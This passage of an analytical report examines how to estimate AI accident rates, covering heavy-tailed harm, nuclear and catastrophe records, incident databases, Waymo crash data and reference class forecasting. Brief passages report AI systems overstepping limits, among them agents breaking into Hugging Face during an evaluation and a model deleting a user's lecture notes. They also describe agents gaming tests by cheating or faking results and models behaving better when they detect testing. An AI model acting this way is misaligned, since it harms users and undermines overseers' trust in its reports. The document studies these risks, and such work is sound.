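| Expected injuries per product | 11.0 | 10.2 |

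The rate falls by 80% and the expected harm by only 7%.

This answer is weaker if the critics' mistake was to leave out harmless products. If the class really had 10,000 products, the rate and the expected injuries per product would both fall by 90%, but the class as a whole would still injure the same number of people per decade. Correcting for missing harmless products therefore matters a great deal to a regulator considering one more AI product, but much less to someone estimating the industry's total harm.

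### Power laws and the missing mean

Researchers often describe heavy-tailed harm with a power law. If m is the smallest harm that counts, the chance that a harmful event is larger than x is:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundredth as common. If α is 1, they are a tenth as common.

We can see the effect on the mean by dividing the events into bands, each covering harms ten times as large as those in the band below. When α is 1, events in each band are ten times as harmful and a tenth as common as those in the band below, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. If severity has no limit, the bands never end, so the mean is infinite. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before it, so the mean is infinite too. When α is above 1, the additions shrink fast enough that the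 mean is finite, and it equals αm/(α − 1).

Real harm has a maximum, since there are only so many people to injure. But if α is 1 or less, the mean depends on a maximum that nobody may ever have observed. In this table the smallest harm is one injury:

| α | Mean if no event can exceed 10,000 injuries | Mean if no event can exceed 1 million | Mean with no maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
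| 1 | 9.2 | 13.8 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

A short record usually understates such a mean. If α is 1 and the maximum is 1 million, half of the mean of 13.8 comes from events with more than 1,000 injuries, but only about one event in 1,000 is that large. A record of 20 events has a 98% chance of containing no event of that size. In the other 2% of records, the average will be far too high. For example, a single event with 100,000 injuries would raise it to at least 5,000. An analyst who starts looking for data just after a disaster is likely to have a record with an inflated average.

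### Catastrophes since 1500

Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters to estimate how often the worst events happen. Seventeen events killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt found that the frequency of these events was roughly inversely proportional to their severity, and so put the rate of events that kill 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year.

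Events ten times as severe occur a tenth as often, so α is about 1. Multiplying each rate by the smallest loss it covers gives an expected loss of 0.02% of humanity a year in both cases (2% × 1% and 0.2% × 10%). Allowing for the larger events within each band raises each figure to about 0.046%. With 8 billion people, that averages about 3.7 million deaths a year from events that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity, and another 3.7 million from events that kill more. If half of the events in the lower band had killed fewer than 1%, the rate of catastrophes would fall by almost half, but the expected deaths would fall by only about a quarter.

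These figures rest on very few events. The rate of events that kill 10% comes from the fitted curve, not a separate count, and the curve implies only about one such event since 1500. Even if all 17 death tolls were exact, the standard error of α would be about 0.24 (α divided by the square root of 17), so α could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. If the 2% rate is right, the rate of events that kill 10% could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.6% a year. Depending on α, the upper band could add anywhere from a third to three times as much expected loss as the lower band.

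Steinhardt also warns that many of the historical death tolls are guesswork. Recorded catastrophes become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because records improved. The curve fits smaller events poorly. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but the lists show 0.08. The lists may miss many of these events, or the true distribution may be log-normal. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster than a power law, so in that case the curve may overestimate the rate of the largest events.

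The curve can't hold at the highest severities. It implies that an event that kills everyone happens about once every 5,000 years, but our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years. That is strong evidence against so high a rate, unless one accepts the anthropic shadow argument.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has a more detailed record, because researchers have estimated what each accident cost. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) covers 216 accidents and lesser incidents from 1952 to 2014, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. The ten costliest made up about 94% of the total cost, and two of those, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, made up 84%.

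In their 2015 preprint *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used 174 events and put α at about 0.55 for accidents since 1980. With an exponent that low, the average yearly cost depends on how costly the worst possible accident is. From the same accident record, they estimated the yearly average at about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one ten times as costly is possible.

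They also found that accidents per reactor had become less frequent since the 1970s. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Someone who followed only the number of accidents and their typical cost would have thought the industry was getting safer, even though its two costliest accidents came after 1979.

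Some nuclear experts reject this kind of analysis, arguing that old accidents are a poor guide to new ones because every reactor is different and the industry fixes the weaknesses each accident exposes. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* offers some evidence for this, reporting that the frequency of reactor core damage in the United States fell by a factor of five from 1992 to 2005. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers also deal with companies that learn from accidents, and still find stable patterns in their losses. However, their forecasts leave out any improvements made after Fukushima.

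The nuclear industry argues that it is safe mostly by citing its low accident rate. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts two major accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). We can't estimate the expected harm from this rate alone when two accidents account for most of the cost.

The quality of the data was a more serious problem, and Wheatley and Sornette later helped build a replacement database. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, describe it as much better than the earlier one and argue that accidents at experimental reactors and weapons sites don't belong in the record of commercial plants. Their 870 civilian events still show a heavy tail, with Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island accounting for about 80% of the cost. Pazsit and Avdic (2026),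 in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, also used the newer database and concluded more cautiously that severity "may follow a power law".

The costs are debatable. The 2018 database puts Three Mile Island at $110 billion to $225 billion, but that includes $100 billion to $200 billion for safety improvements at plants worldwide, which presumably prevented other accidents. It puts Fukushima at $244 billion to $415 billion, compared with $166 billion in the 2016 paper. Harm to life and health made up less than a tenth of the Fukushima figure, and replacing the lost electricity cost much more. Some of the harm came from the response. Hazards Forum's *Managing the risks and consequences of a large polluting accident* describes a British study which found that the relocation of more than 100,000 people after Fukushima was far too large. Anyone estimating the cost of AI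 accidents would also have to decide whether to count the cost of the response if, for example, a government shut down a useful system for years after one bad failure.

A technology whose harms have a heavy tail can also do little harm in total. *The Full Costs of Electricity Provision* (2018), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, reproduces estimates that, for each terawatt-hour of electricity in Europe, coal causes 24.5 deaths from air pollution and nuclear power causes 0.052 deaths, including cancer deaths from accidents. Coal does its harm steadily, without a single-day disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The estimates date from 2007, before Fukushima, but the gap is more than 400-fold.

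Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about cost in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They multiplied a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year by an average cost of $100 billion, which gives $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is several times less than the harm from fossil fuels. One of the researchers worked at a nuclear plant, and the chosen rate is lower than the historical average of five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years. But using that average would only raise the cost to about 0.33 cents per kilowatt-hour.

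### Copies that fail together

Many copies of one AI model can share a flaw, and this is probably the clearest reason to expect heavy-tailed AI accidents. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use triage software that has a 1% chance of failing at each hospital in any year. The failures could be independent, or the copies could be so alike that they all fail together.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
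|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | practically zero | 1% |

Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because hospitals differ in their patients, settings and staff.

A shared flaw can raise the average harm even though it doesn't raise the average number of failures. If the software fails at one hospital, staff can send patients to another, but they can't do that if it fails everywhere on the same day. If a lone failure kills one patient and a general failure kills five at each hospital, an average of ten hospital failures a year leads to ten expected deaths when failures are independent and 50 when they come from a shared flaw.

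A shared flaw also makes a clean record much less reassuring. If all the copies fail together, ten years without a failure at 1,000 hospitals count as only ten safe cases, which rule out only yearly failure rates above about 26%. If the copies failed independently, the same record would count as 10,000 safe cases and put the yearly rate below 0.03% by the rule of three.

Separate systems can also fail together if they depend on the same service. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms whose AI agents share a piece of software. Most incidents affect one firm, but each has a probability s of disrupting the service for everyone. If the expected number of incidents is N, the chance of at least one common loss is:

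1 − e^(−sN)

If s, the chance that an incident spreads, is one in 1,000, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 incidents spreads. Rare spillovers can therefore add up quickly as use grows, but nobody has measured s.

### Other reasons to expect a heavy tail

Steinhardt observes that the causes of past catastrophes either began on a very large scale, as climate changes do, or could spread by copying themselves or coordinating, as diseases and armies do. AI can copy itself and might learn to coordinate better than people. Steinhardt expected AI to add ten percentage points to a 5% chance of an event killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years. This estimate is based on personal judgment rather than the historical count. Steinhardt also gives the main argument against it, that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale.

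Accidents might also grow suddenly once they pass some threshold. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyzes mathematically how abrupt jumps in an AI system's behavior could produce heavy-tailed outcomes. Nuclear power may offer a precedent. The four largest radiation releases in the 2015 preprint were bigger than a power law fitted to the others would predict, which suggests that accidents beyond a certain size run out of control. (The "dragon kings" of the title are extreme events of this kind.)

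There is little direct evidence about AI. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 language models. For 17 of them, the number of errors fell more slowly with severity than an exponential distribution, a standard thin-tailed curve, would predict. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21. But the scale had only eight levels above zero, so it couldn't show how bad the worst errors get, and a severe error does no harm if nobody acts on it.

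Larger collections of incidents don't solve this yet. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses severity ratings for 1,498 incidents, but these only rank the harms. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so we can't calculate α or a mean from the ratings.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses are rising. An early loss came from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot made up, and more recent losses include a growing number of lawsuits over deaths. This pattern resembles that of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. However, the largest loss would rise with more use even if the tail of the loss distribution stayed the same. If α is 1, ten times as many incidents should produce a largest loss about ten times as big.

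Losses from computer failures and attacks are a closer comparison to AI accidents than reactor accidents are. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds that a power law plausibly describes the smaller losses, and extrapolates it to events that cost $100 billion or more. There are too few large events to test the extrapolation directly, so it depends on assuming that large and small losses follow the same distribution.

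### What could cap the damage

An operator who can halt a system quickly can stop a small accident from becoming a large one. This helps more when α is lower, because the tail is heavier. In the earlier example, where the worst accident injures 1 million people, suppose that operators could stop every accident at 10,000 injuries. This would cut the mean by about 80% if α is 0.5, by about a quarter if α is 1, and by almost nothing if α is 2.

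*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) makes this argument about cryptocurrency systems, some of which have an emergency stop. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that a stop could have reduced, so most of its value lies in containing the largest incidents. These were deliberate thefts, but the same arithmetic applies to accidents. The estimated power-law exponent (α = 1.33) is doubtful because the paper treats a very low p-value as support for the power law, while in the usual version of that test a low p-value is evidence against it. The analysis also excludes more than $70 billion of losses from wider financial collapses, which no emergency stop could have prevented.

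An off switch for AI has similar gaps, since it can't reach downloaded copies and does little about harm that nobody has noticed. Switching off a model that thousands of hospitals rely on could itself be a disaster. Hospitals could limit the damage from any one flaw by using several models that don't share training data or depend on the same service. Developers can also release a new version to a small share of users first, which caps the harm from flaws that show up quickly.

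Insurers usually cap their payouts, and Wheatley and colleagues point out that governments and the public bear all losses above the cap. Payouts for AI accidents could therefore look thin-tailed even if the harm is not.

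## What AI's own incident records can show

If AI had a reliable accident rate of its own, nobody would need to borrow one from drugs or chemicals and guess at the adjustment factor k. Several organizations now collect reports of harm from AI, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how much the systems were used. Nobody knows that for nearly every kind of system, with driverless cars the main exception.

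### How the databases gather cases

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. People submit news articles and other published reports, and editors decide whether each one describes harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A research assistant found the first cases by starting from links that two researchers had assembled, then reading the top three pages of related Google searches. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that companies had no legal duty to report such incidents, so the collection depends on cases notorious enough to reach the press or the research literature. It says readers should treat the database as representing "public incidents", not all incidents.

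The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection that uses software instead of editors. A news service groups about 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 events a day that concern AI. An event counts as an incident if AI led to actual harm, and as a hazard if harm is only plausible. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the results are probably only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur worldwide.

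| Collection | Period | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 incidents |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 incidents |
| OECD monitor | January 2026, its highest month up to then | 435 incidents |
| OECD monitor | All years, to early December 2026 | about 19,533 incidents and hazards |

The first three figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, and the last from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Its yearly totals still change because editors keep adding older cases. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that they added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton reports 148 from May to July 2026. Both counts go by when the editors added the incidents, some of which may have happened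 much earlier.

The OECD total includes many entries that aren't about accidents. Of 17 entries dated December 1, 2026, six concern harm that hasn't happened, including a forecast of collapsing asset prices and a plan to put a data center in orbit. Most of the other 11 involve deliberate misuse, such as faked photographs of actors, and two seem to cover the same cyberattack on the Canadian government. On a generous reading, perhaps three of the 17 are AI accidents. A clearer example is a November entry about Anthropic's model Claude, which deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit. The professor later recovered them.

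A third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. The tracker is sometimes cited as a separate count, but a rise in both the tracker and the database is a single piece of evidence.

The tracker is still useful for separating accidents from misuse. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* labeled 51% of the incidents as intentionally caused, and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the initiative's timeline. So accidents have grown more slowly than the total. For example, if 40% of the 233 incidents in 2024 and 60% of the 362 in 2025 were intentional (both shares are invented), accidents would have risen only from about 140 to 145, while the total rose by 55%.

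### What the collections miss

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analyzed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. They warn that the incidents are neither complete nor representative of AI harms. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, much as they prefer covering homicides to covering heart disease. Only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, and nearly all of those come from articles in English. Harms that nobody has investigated or learned to describe are likely to be missing.

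The incident counts also depend on the habits of a few people. Most submitters have sent in one report, but a handful have sent in hundreds. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this cluster may reflect the interests of a small team of editors. One prolific submitter told them about looking for more articles on an incident until the articles stopped being interesting or time ran out.

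Companies know more about their systems than reporters do and could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely have. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses to incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these didn't meet the database's own definition of a response, which requires a direct and proactive acknowledgment from whoever built or ran the system.

These are mostly reasons to think the databases undercount harm. There is some overcounting too, because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near misses. One of its earliest entries is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

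### Why a count can rise

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. What this implies about safety depends on the other two terms:

| Amount of use | Share of harms recorded | Implied change in harms per use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
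| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Doubled | Down 61% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

The scenario in the last row is plausible. Human editors can handle only so many cases, so the share they record could fall as harms become more common. Journalists may also lose interest in a type of failure they have already covered many times. But reporters now pay far more attention to AI than they did a few years ago, which should raise the share.

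One way to adjust for press attention is to divide the number of incidents by the number of news stories about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD monitor, reports that this ratio has stayed stable while the number of incidents has grown. According to the monitor's own page, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Neither result is strong evidence about safety, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' share prices, the ratio would fall even if no system had become safer.

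A survey gives a better denominator, though a crude one. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organizations had experienced any AI incidents. The share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's count rose by 55%. Among the organizations with incidents, however, the share reporting three to five grew from 30% to 50%. This may mean that organizations already having trouble were having more of it, or only that they were using AI more. The survey depends on what managers know and are willing to admit, and Stanford HAI notes that it left out China.

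### What counts as one incident

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the database, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some kinds are ambiguous no matter how carefully editors work.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. The scandal eventually brought down the Dutch government, but the database has a single entry for it, so an analyst who counts entries gives it the same weight as a chatbot's offensive joke.

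A popular product can also fail in the same way repeatedly. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 5,000 people, database editors could record one incident or 5,000. They have proposed grouping such repeats as "variants" of one incident. That keeps the database manageable, but it hides the increase in harm that would come with wider use.

Other harms are visible only across large groups of people. One entry describes a claim that YouTube's recommendations showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. No single viewer was clearly injured, so there is nothing obvious to count.

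It may be impossible to establish whether AI caused a harm, because that depends on what would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues point out that even developers may not know, for example if nobody kept the logs. A legal duty to report would therefore reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

Severity is also hard to grade. In a pilot study for the MIT tracker, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports their agreement as 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, but this is a low standard. Such unreliable grading is a serious weakness if a few extreme cases make up most of the harm, because the total then depends on grading those cases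 correctly.

### Choosing a denominator

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that the lack of any measure of use is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. In hiring, for example, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, and most employers with such software rely on it for the first round of screening. But employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in a decision, and vendors don't publish how much their software is used, so nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI has influenced.

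Hospitals keep better records than most employers, but they still have to choose among at least three denominators. The narrowest is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not anyone looks at it. The next is an assisted decision, in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds. The broadest is a patient encounter in which AI was active in any way.

Suppose that AI contributes to 50 injuries a year at a hospital with 20,000 patient stays, and that each stay involves 200 outputs and five assisted decisions. (All these numbers are invented, though Santoro does say that one stay can trigger hundreds of outputs.)

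| Denominator | Number per year | Rate of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 4 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| Assisted decisions | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Patient stays | 20,000 | 1 in 400 |

A software company would presumably prefer to quote the first rate, and a patient would want the third. Santoro adds that each unit suggests a different view of who is responsible. The assisted decision seems the most useful of the three units for an accident rate, because that is where AI can change what happens to the patient. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, but better logging could fix that.

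Even a perfect count of decisions wouldn't show which injuries AI caused. In the Massachusetts study of hospital safety, 23.6% of stays involved an adverse event. At that rate, about 4,700 of the 20,000 patients would have one without AI, and 50 more would be almost impossible to notice. If the hospital randomly gave half of its patients AI-assisted care for a year, the difference between the groups would be about a quarter of a percentage point, and chance could easily produce a larger one. Santoro accepts that answering the causal question requires a controlled comparison, but treats that question as separate from counting.

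Santoro also wants hospitals to break the figures down by race, gender and insurance status. This matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because a system that is dangerous for 10% of patients can still look safe on average.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars avoid most of these difficulties. A crash is a distinct event, a mile is an obvious unit of exposure, and human drivers provide a comparison. The largest published record comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

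Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer crashes. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the reduction was 82%, or 357 crashes. We can work out the approximate counts and rates from those figures:

| | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |
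| Per million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | about 78 | about 435 |
| Per million miles | 0.29 | 1.60 |

The advantage for serious crashes is far too large to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain because it rests on about three events. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The result has been steady so far, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction over the 220 million miles up to March.

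Death rates are even harder to estimate. By the rule of three, 271 million miles without a fatal crash would not rule out a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for all American driving. Because the cars run similar software and could fail together, that bound may be too low.

The main dispute is whether the human figures describe comparable driving. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A national average would be the wrong benchmark, and even a citywide one could mislead, because taxis spend more of their time on busy streets than most private cars do. If those streets have more crashes per mile, a citywide benchmark makes Waymo look worse than it is. The company therefore also publishes a "dynamic" benchmark, which adjusts the human rate to the places where its cars drive.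 But the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so sober drivers in new cars would be a tougher comparison.

Reporting thresholds mainly distort comparisons of minor crashes. Companies such as Waymo have had to report even quite small collisions to the federal road safety regulator, while people who scrape bumpers in a parking lot often tell nobody. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore be unfair to Waymo without a correction for unreported human crashes. Crashes that seriously injure someone or set off an airbag allow a fairer comparison because fewer of them go unreported. Reporting rules can also change. Waymo (2025) notes that an amended federal reporting order took effect after June 16, 2025, so a change in the number of reported minor crashes after that date may be due to the new rules rather than to any change in driving.

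Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the count includes cases in which a person drove into a Waymo car that was operating correctly. The rate of AI accidents must therefore be lower than the crash rate.

An AI system can have a well-measured accident rate that is much lower than the human one. Lists of AI disasters can give the opposite impression, since they regularly include crashes by self-driving cars. But Waymo's rate is not a sound estimate for chatbots or hospital software, because Waymo spent years testing one product for one task before it removed the driver, and few other AI products are tested nearly as much.

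### Failure rates from tests

Tests have a known denominator because the tester knows how many runs there were. Suppose a tester puts several AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat on a task, and the best model cheats in 1% of runs and the worst in 60% (invented figures).

These are not accident rates. Testers choose scenarios in which cheating is possible and tempting, just as toxicologists tend to test the chemicals they already suspect. And cheating isn't in itself an accident. An agent that fakes a test result has done something its user didn't want, but nobody is harmed until someone relies on the result. To get from one rate to the other, we need two more numbers:

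accidents per task = share of tasks that offer such a temptation × cheating rate × share of cheats that do harm

If one ordinary task in 1,000 resembled the scenarios and one cheat in 100 did harm, a cheating rate of 60% would lead to six accidents per million tasks, and a rate of 1% would lead to one per 10 million. The one-in-1,000 and one-in-100 figures are both guesses, and the accident rate would be 100 times higher if one task in ten resembled the scenarios.

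Tests can also make AI look safer than it is. Twenty-five scenarios can't cover everything people ask agents to do, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. The number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. A cheating rate of 4% could describe a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or one that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, and these models would cause different problems in ordinary use. Such tests are probably best for comparing models, since every model faces the same scenarios and a gap as wide as 1% to 60% is unlikely to disappear in practice.

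In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a test can itself cause harm, but to estimate how often this happens, we would need to know how many comparable evaluations ended without a break-in.

### What companies have to report

Better incident data will probably have to come from laws that require reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's rule mainly concerns illegal content.

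In the EU, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A broader duty for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has been moving to postpone the rules for those systems until December 2027 or beyond. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Under it, developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit when it takes effect in January 2027.

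None of these laws requires companies to report how much people use their systems, so they will improve the count of incidents but won't supply the usage data needed to calculate a rate. The reporting thresholds are also high. California's office may receive very few reports in a typical year, and they will leave out the many small accidents that would help to establish a rate. Even the federal order on driverless cars requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo's crash rate can be calculated because the company publishes its mileage.

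Mandatory reporting can work well when people have a reason to comply. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems, whereas doctors in the median study reported only 6% of adverse drug reactions. They warn that one system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine don't report. AI companies would probably be less reluctant to report usage figures, since doing so doesn't mean admitting fault. They already record how many tasks their models perform, at least for billing. If they had to publish those totals for each product, researchers could turn even a rough count of accidents into a rough rate.

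## Choosing and combining reference classes for AI

Until AI companies publish usage figures, anyone estimating an accident rate for most AI products has to start with the rate for an older reference class and adjust it. The rates for medicine, social programs and chemicals range from 0.05% to 52%, so the estimate depends heavily on which class they choose.

### One case, many classes

An AI tutor for schools is a piece of software, an educational program, a consumer product and something children use without a doctor's approval. Each of these classes has its own rate of harm, so an estimate of the tutor's risk depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

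*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, only ten of whom paid. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether we class him as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian.

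The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rules out the class of all spectators, but it doesn't settle the choice between the scouts and the Canadians, because neither group contains the other. The class of Canadian Boy Scouts is narrower than both, but Alfred is its only member. In such cases, Reichenbach advised finding out more about the overlap. That works here because nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. That person is Alfred. With AI, we can rarely resolve the overlap this way.

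Reichenbach's rule can also fail because narrow classes are small. Lexchin's 528 Canadian drugs gave a withdrawal rate of 4.2%, with a plausible range of 2.5% to 5.9%. If we found 20 drugs that resembled an AI product much more closely, and one had been withdrawn, the rate would be 5% but the plausible range would be about 0.1% to 25%. The rule gives no way to decide how much reliability to give up for a closer match. The two goals conflict badly for AI because the models with the longest records are the least like those now on sale.

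Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects frequency interpretations of probability and versions of all the other main interpretations, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. Someone who says "I just feel 5% confident" still has to explain why the evidence supports 5%, and the explanation will usually involve similar cases.

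Lawyers face the reference class problem whenever a case depends on statistics. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, a legal essay, proposes borrowing the methods statisticians use to choose between models. Roughly, these methods reward a classification for predicting known outcomes well and penalize it for using many categories, because a classification with enough categories can fit any data. We could use them to decide whether to separate AI tutors from AI companions, but only once we have outcomes for both.

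Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem shrinks when people make many predictions instead of one. Suppose one analyst uses medical data to predict that 2% of hospitals with a new AI system will have a serious accident this year, and another uses software data to predict 10%. Nobody can prove either of them right about a single hospital. But if they disagree about 1,000 hospitals, one expects 20 accidents and the other expects 100, so a count at the end of the year will show that at least one of them was wrong. The hospitals they disagree about form a new reference class, and the analysts can use its results to correct their models.

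### The case for the outside view

Forecasters who start from a reference class take the outside view. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and base their forecasts on their own plans and scenarios, which makes the forecasts too optimistic.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the usual illustration, which comes from Kahneman's experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

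The story is weak evidence, as Kahneman has pointed out. In McKinsey Quarterly, he called that forecast's accuracy a fluke and said the outside view should be defended on general grounds. We probably wouldn't have heard about the team if it had finished in two years, so the story was subject to the same kind of selection as thalidomide.

Construction projects provide better evidence. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8%, and roads 20.4%. He also reports that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. His method is to find a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their results, and place the new project within it. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021) found in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the average overrun there fell from 38% to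 5%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a railway costs £138 million and the forecast was £100 million, the overrun is 38%. Raising the forecast to £131 million cuts the overrun to 5% without making the railway any cheaper. So the British result shows that the old average was a good guide to new projects, but not that projects were better run. Only the first point matters here. Park also mentions the worry that managers will spend a generous budget because it is there.

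The wider research is mostly favorable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles and describes several comparisons in which the method beat conventional forecasts, as well as one from Iceland that found no clear reason to switch. In a study of Turkish building projects, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method early on, but other methods did better once the design was finished. It seems sensible to follow the same pattern for AI, relying most on a class of past products before anyone has tested the new one and giving that class less weight as test results come in.

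### Reference class tennis

All of this evidence comes from forecasting projects, such as railways, from past projects of the same kind. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for a new technology, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point much more forcefully. According to LessWrong's *inside outside view*, he objects that the supporting experiments used very similar cases, such as people's optimism about finishing their Christmas shopping this year and last year. The invention of the internet is much less similar to the invention of agriculture. Someone else might compare the internet to television, and then each side can only insist on its own class. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis".

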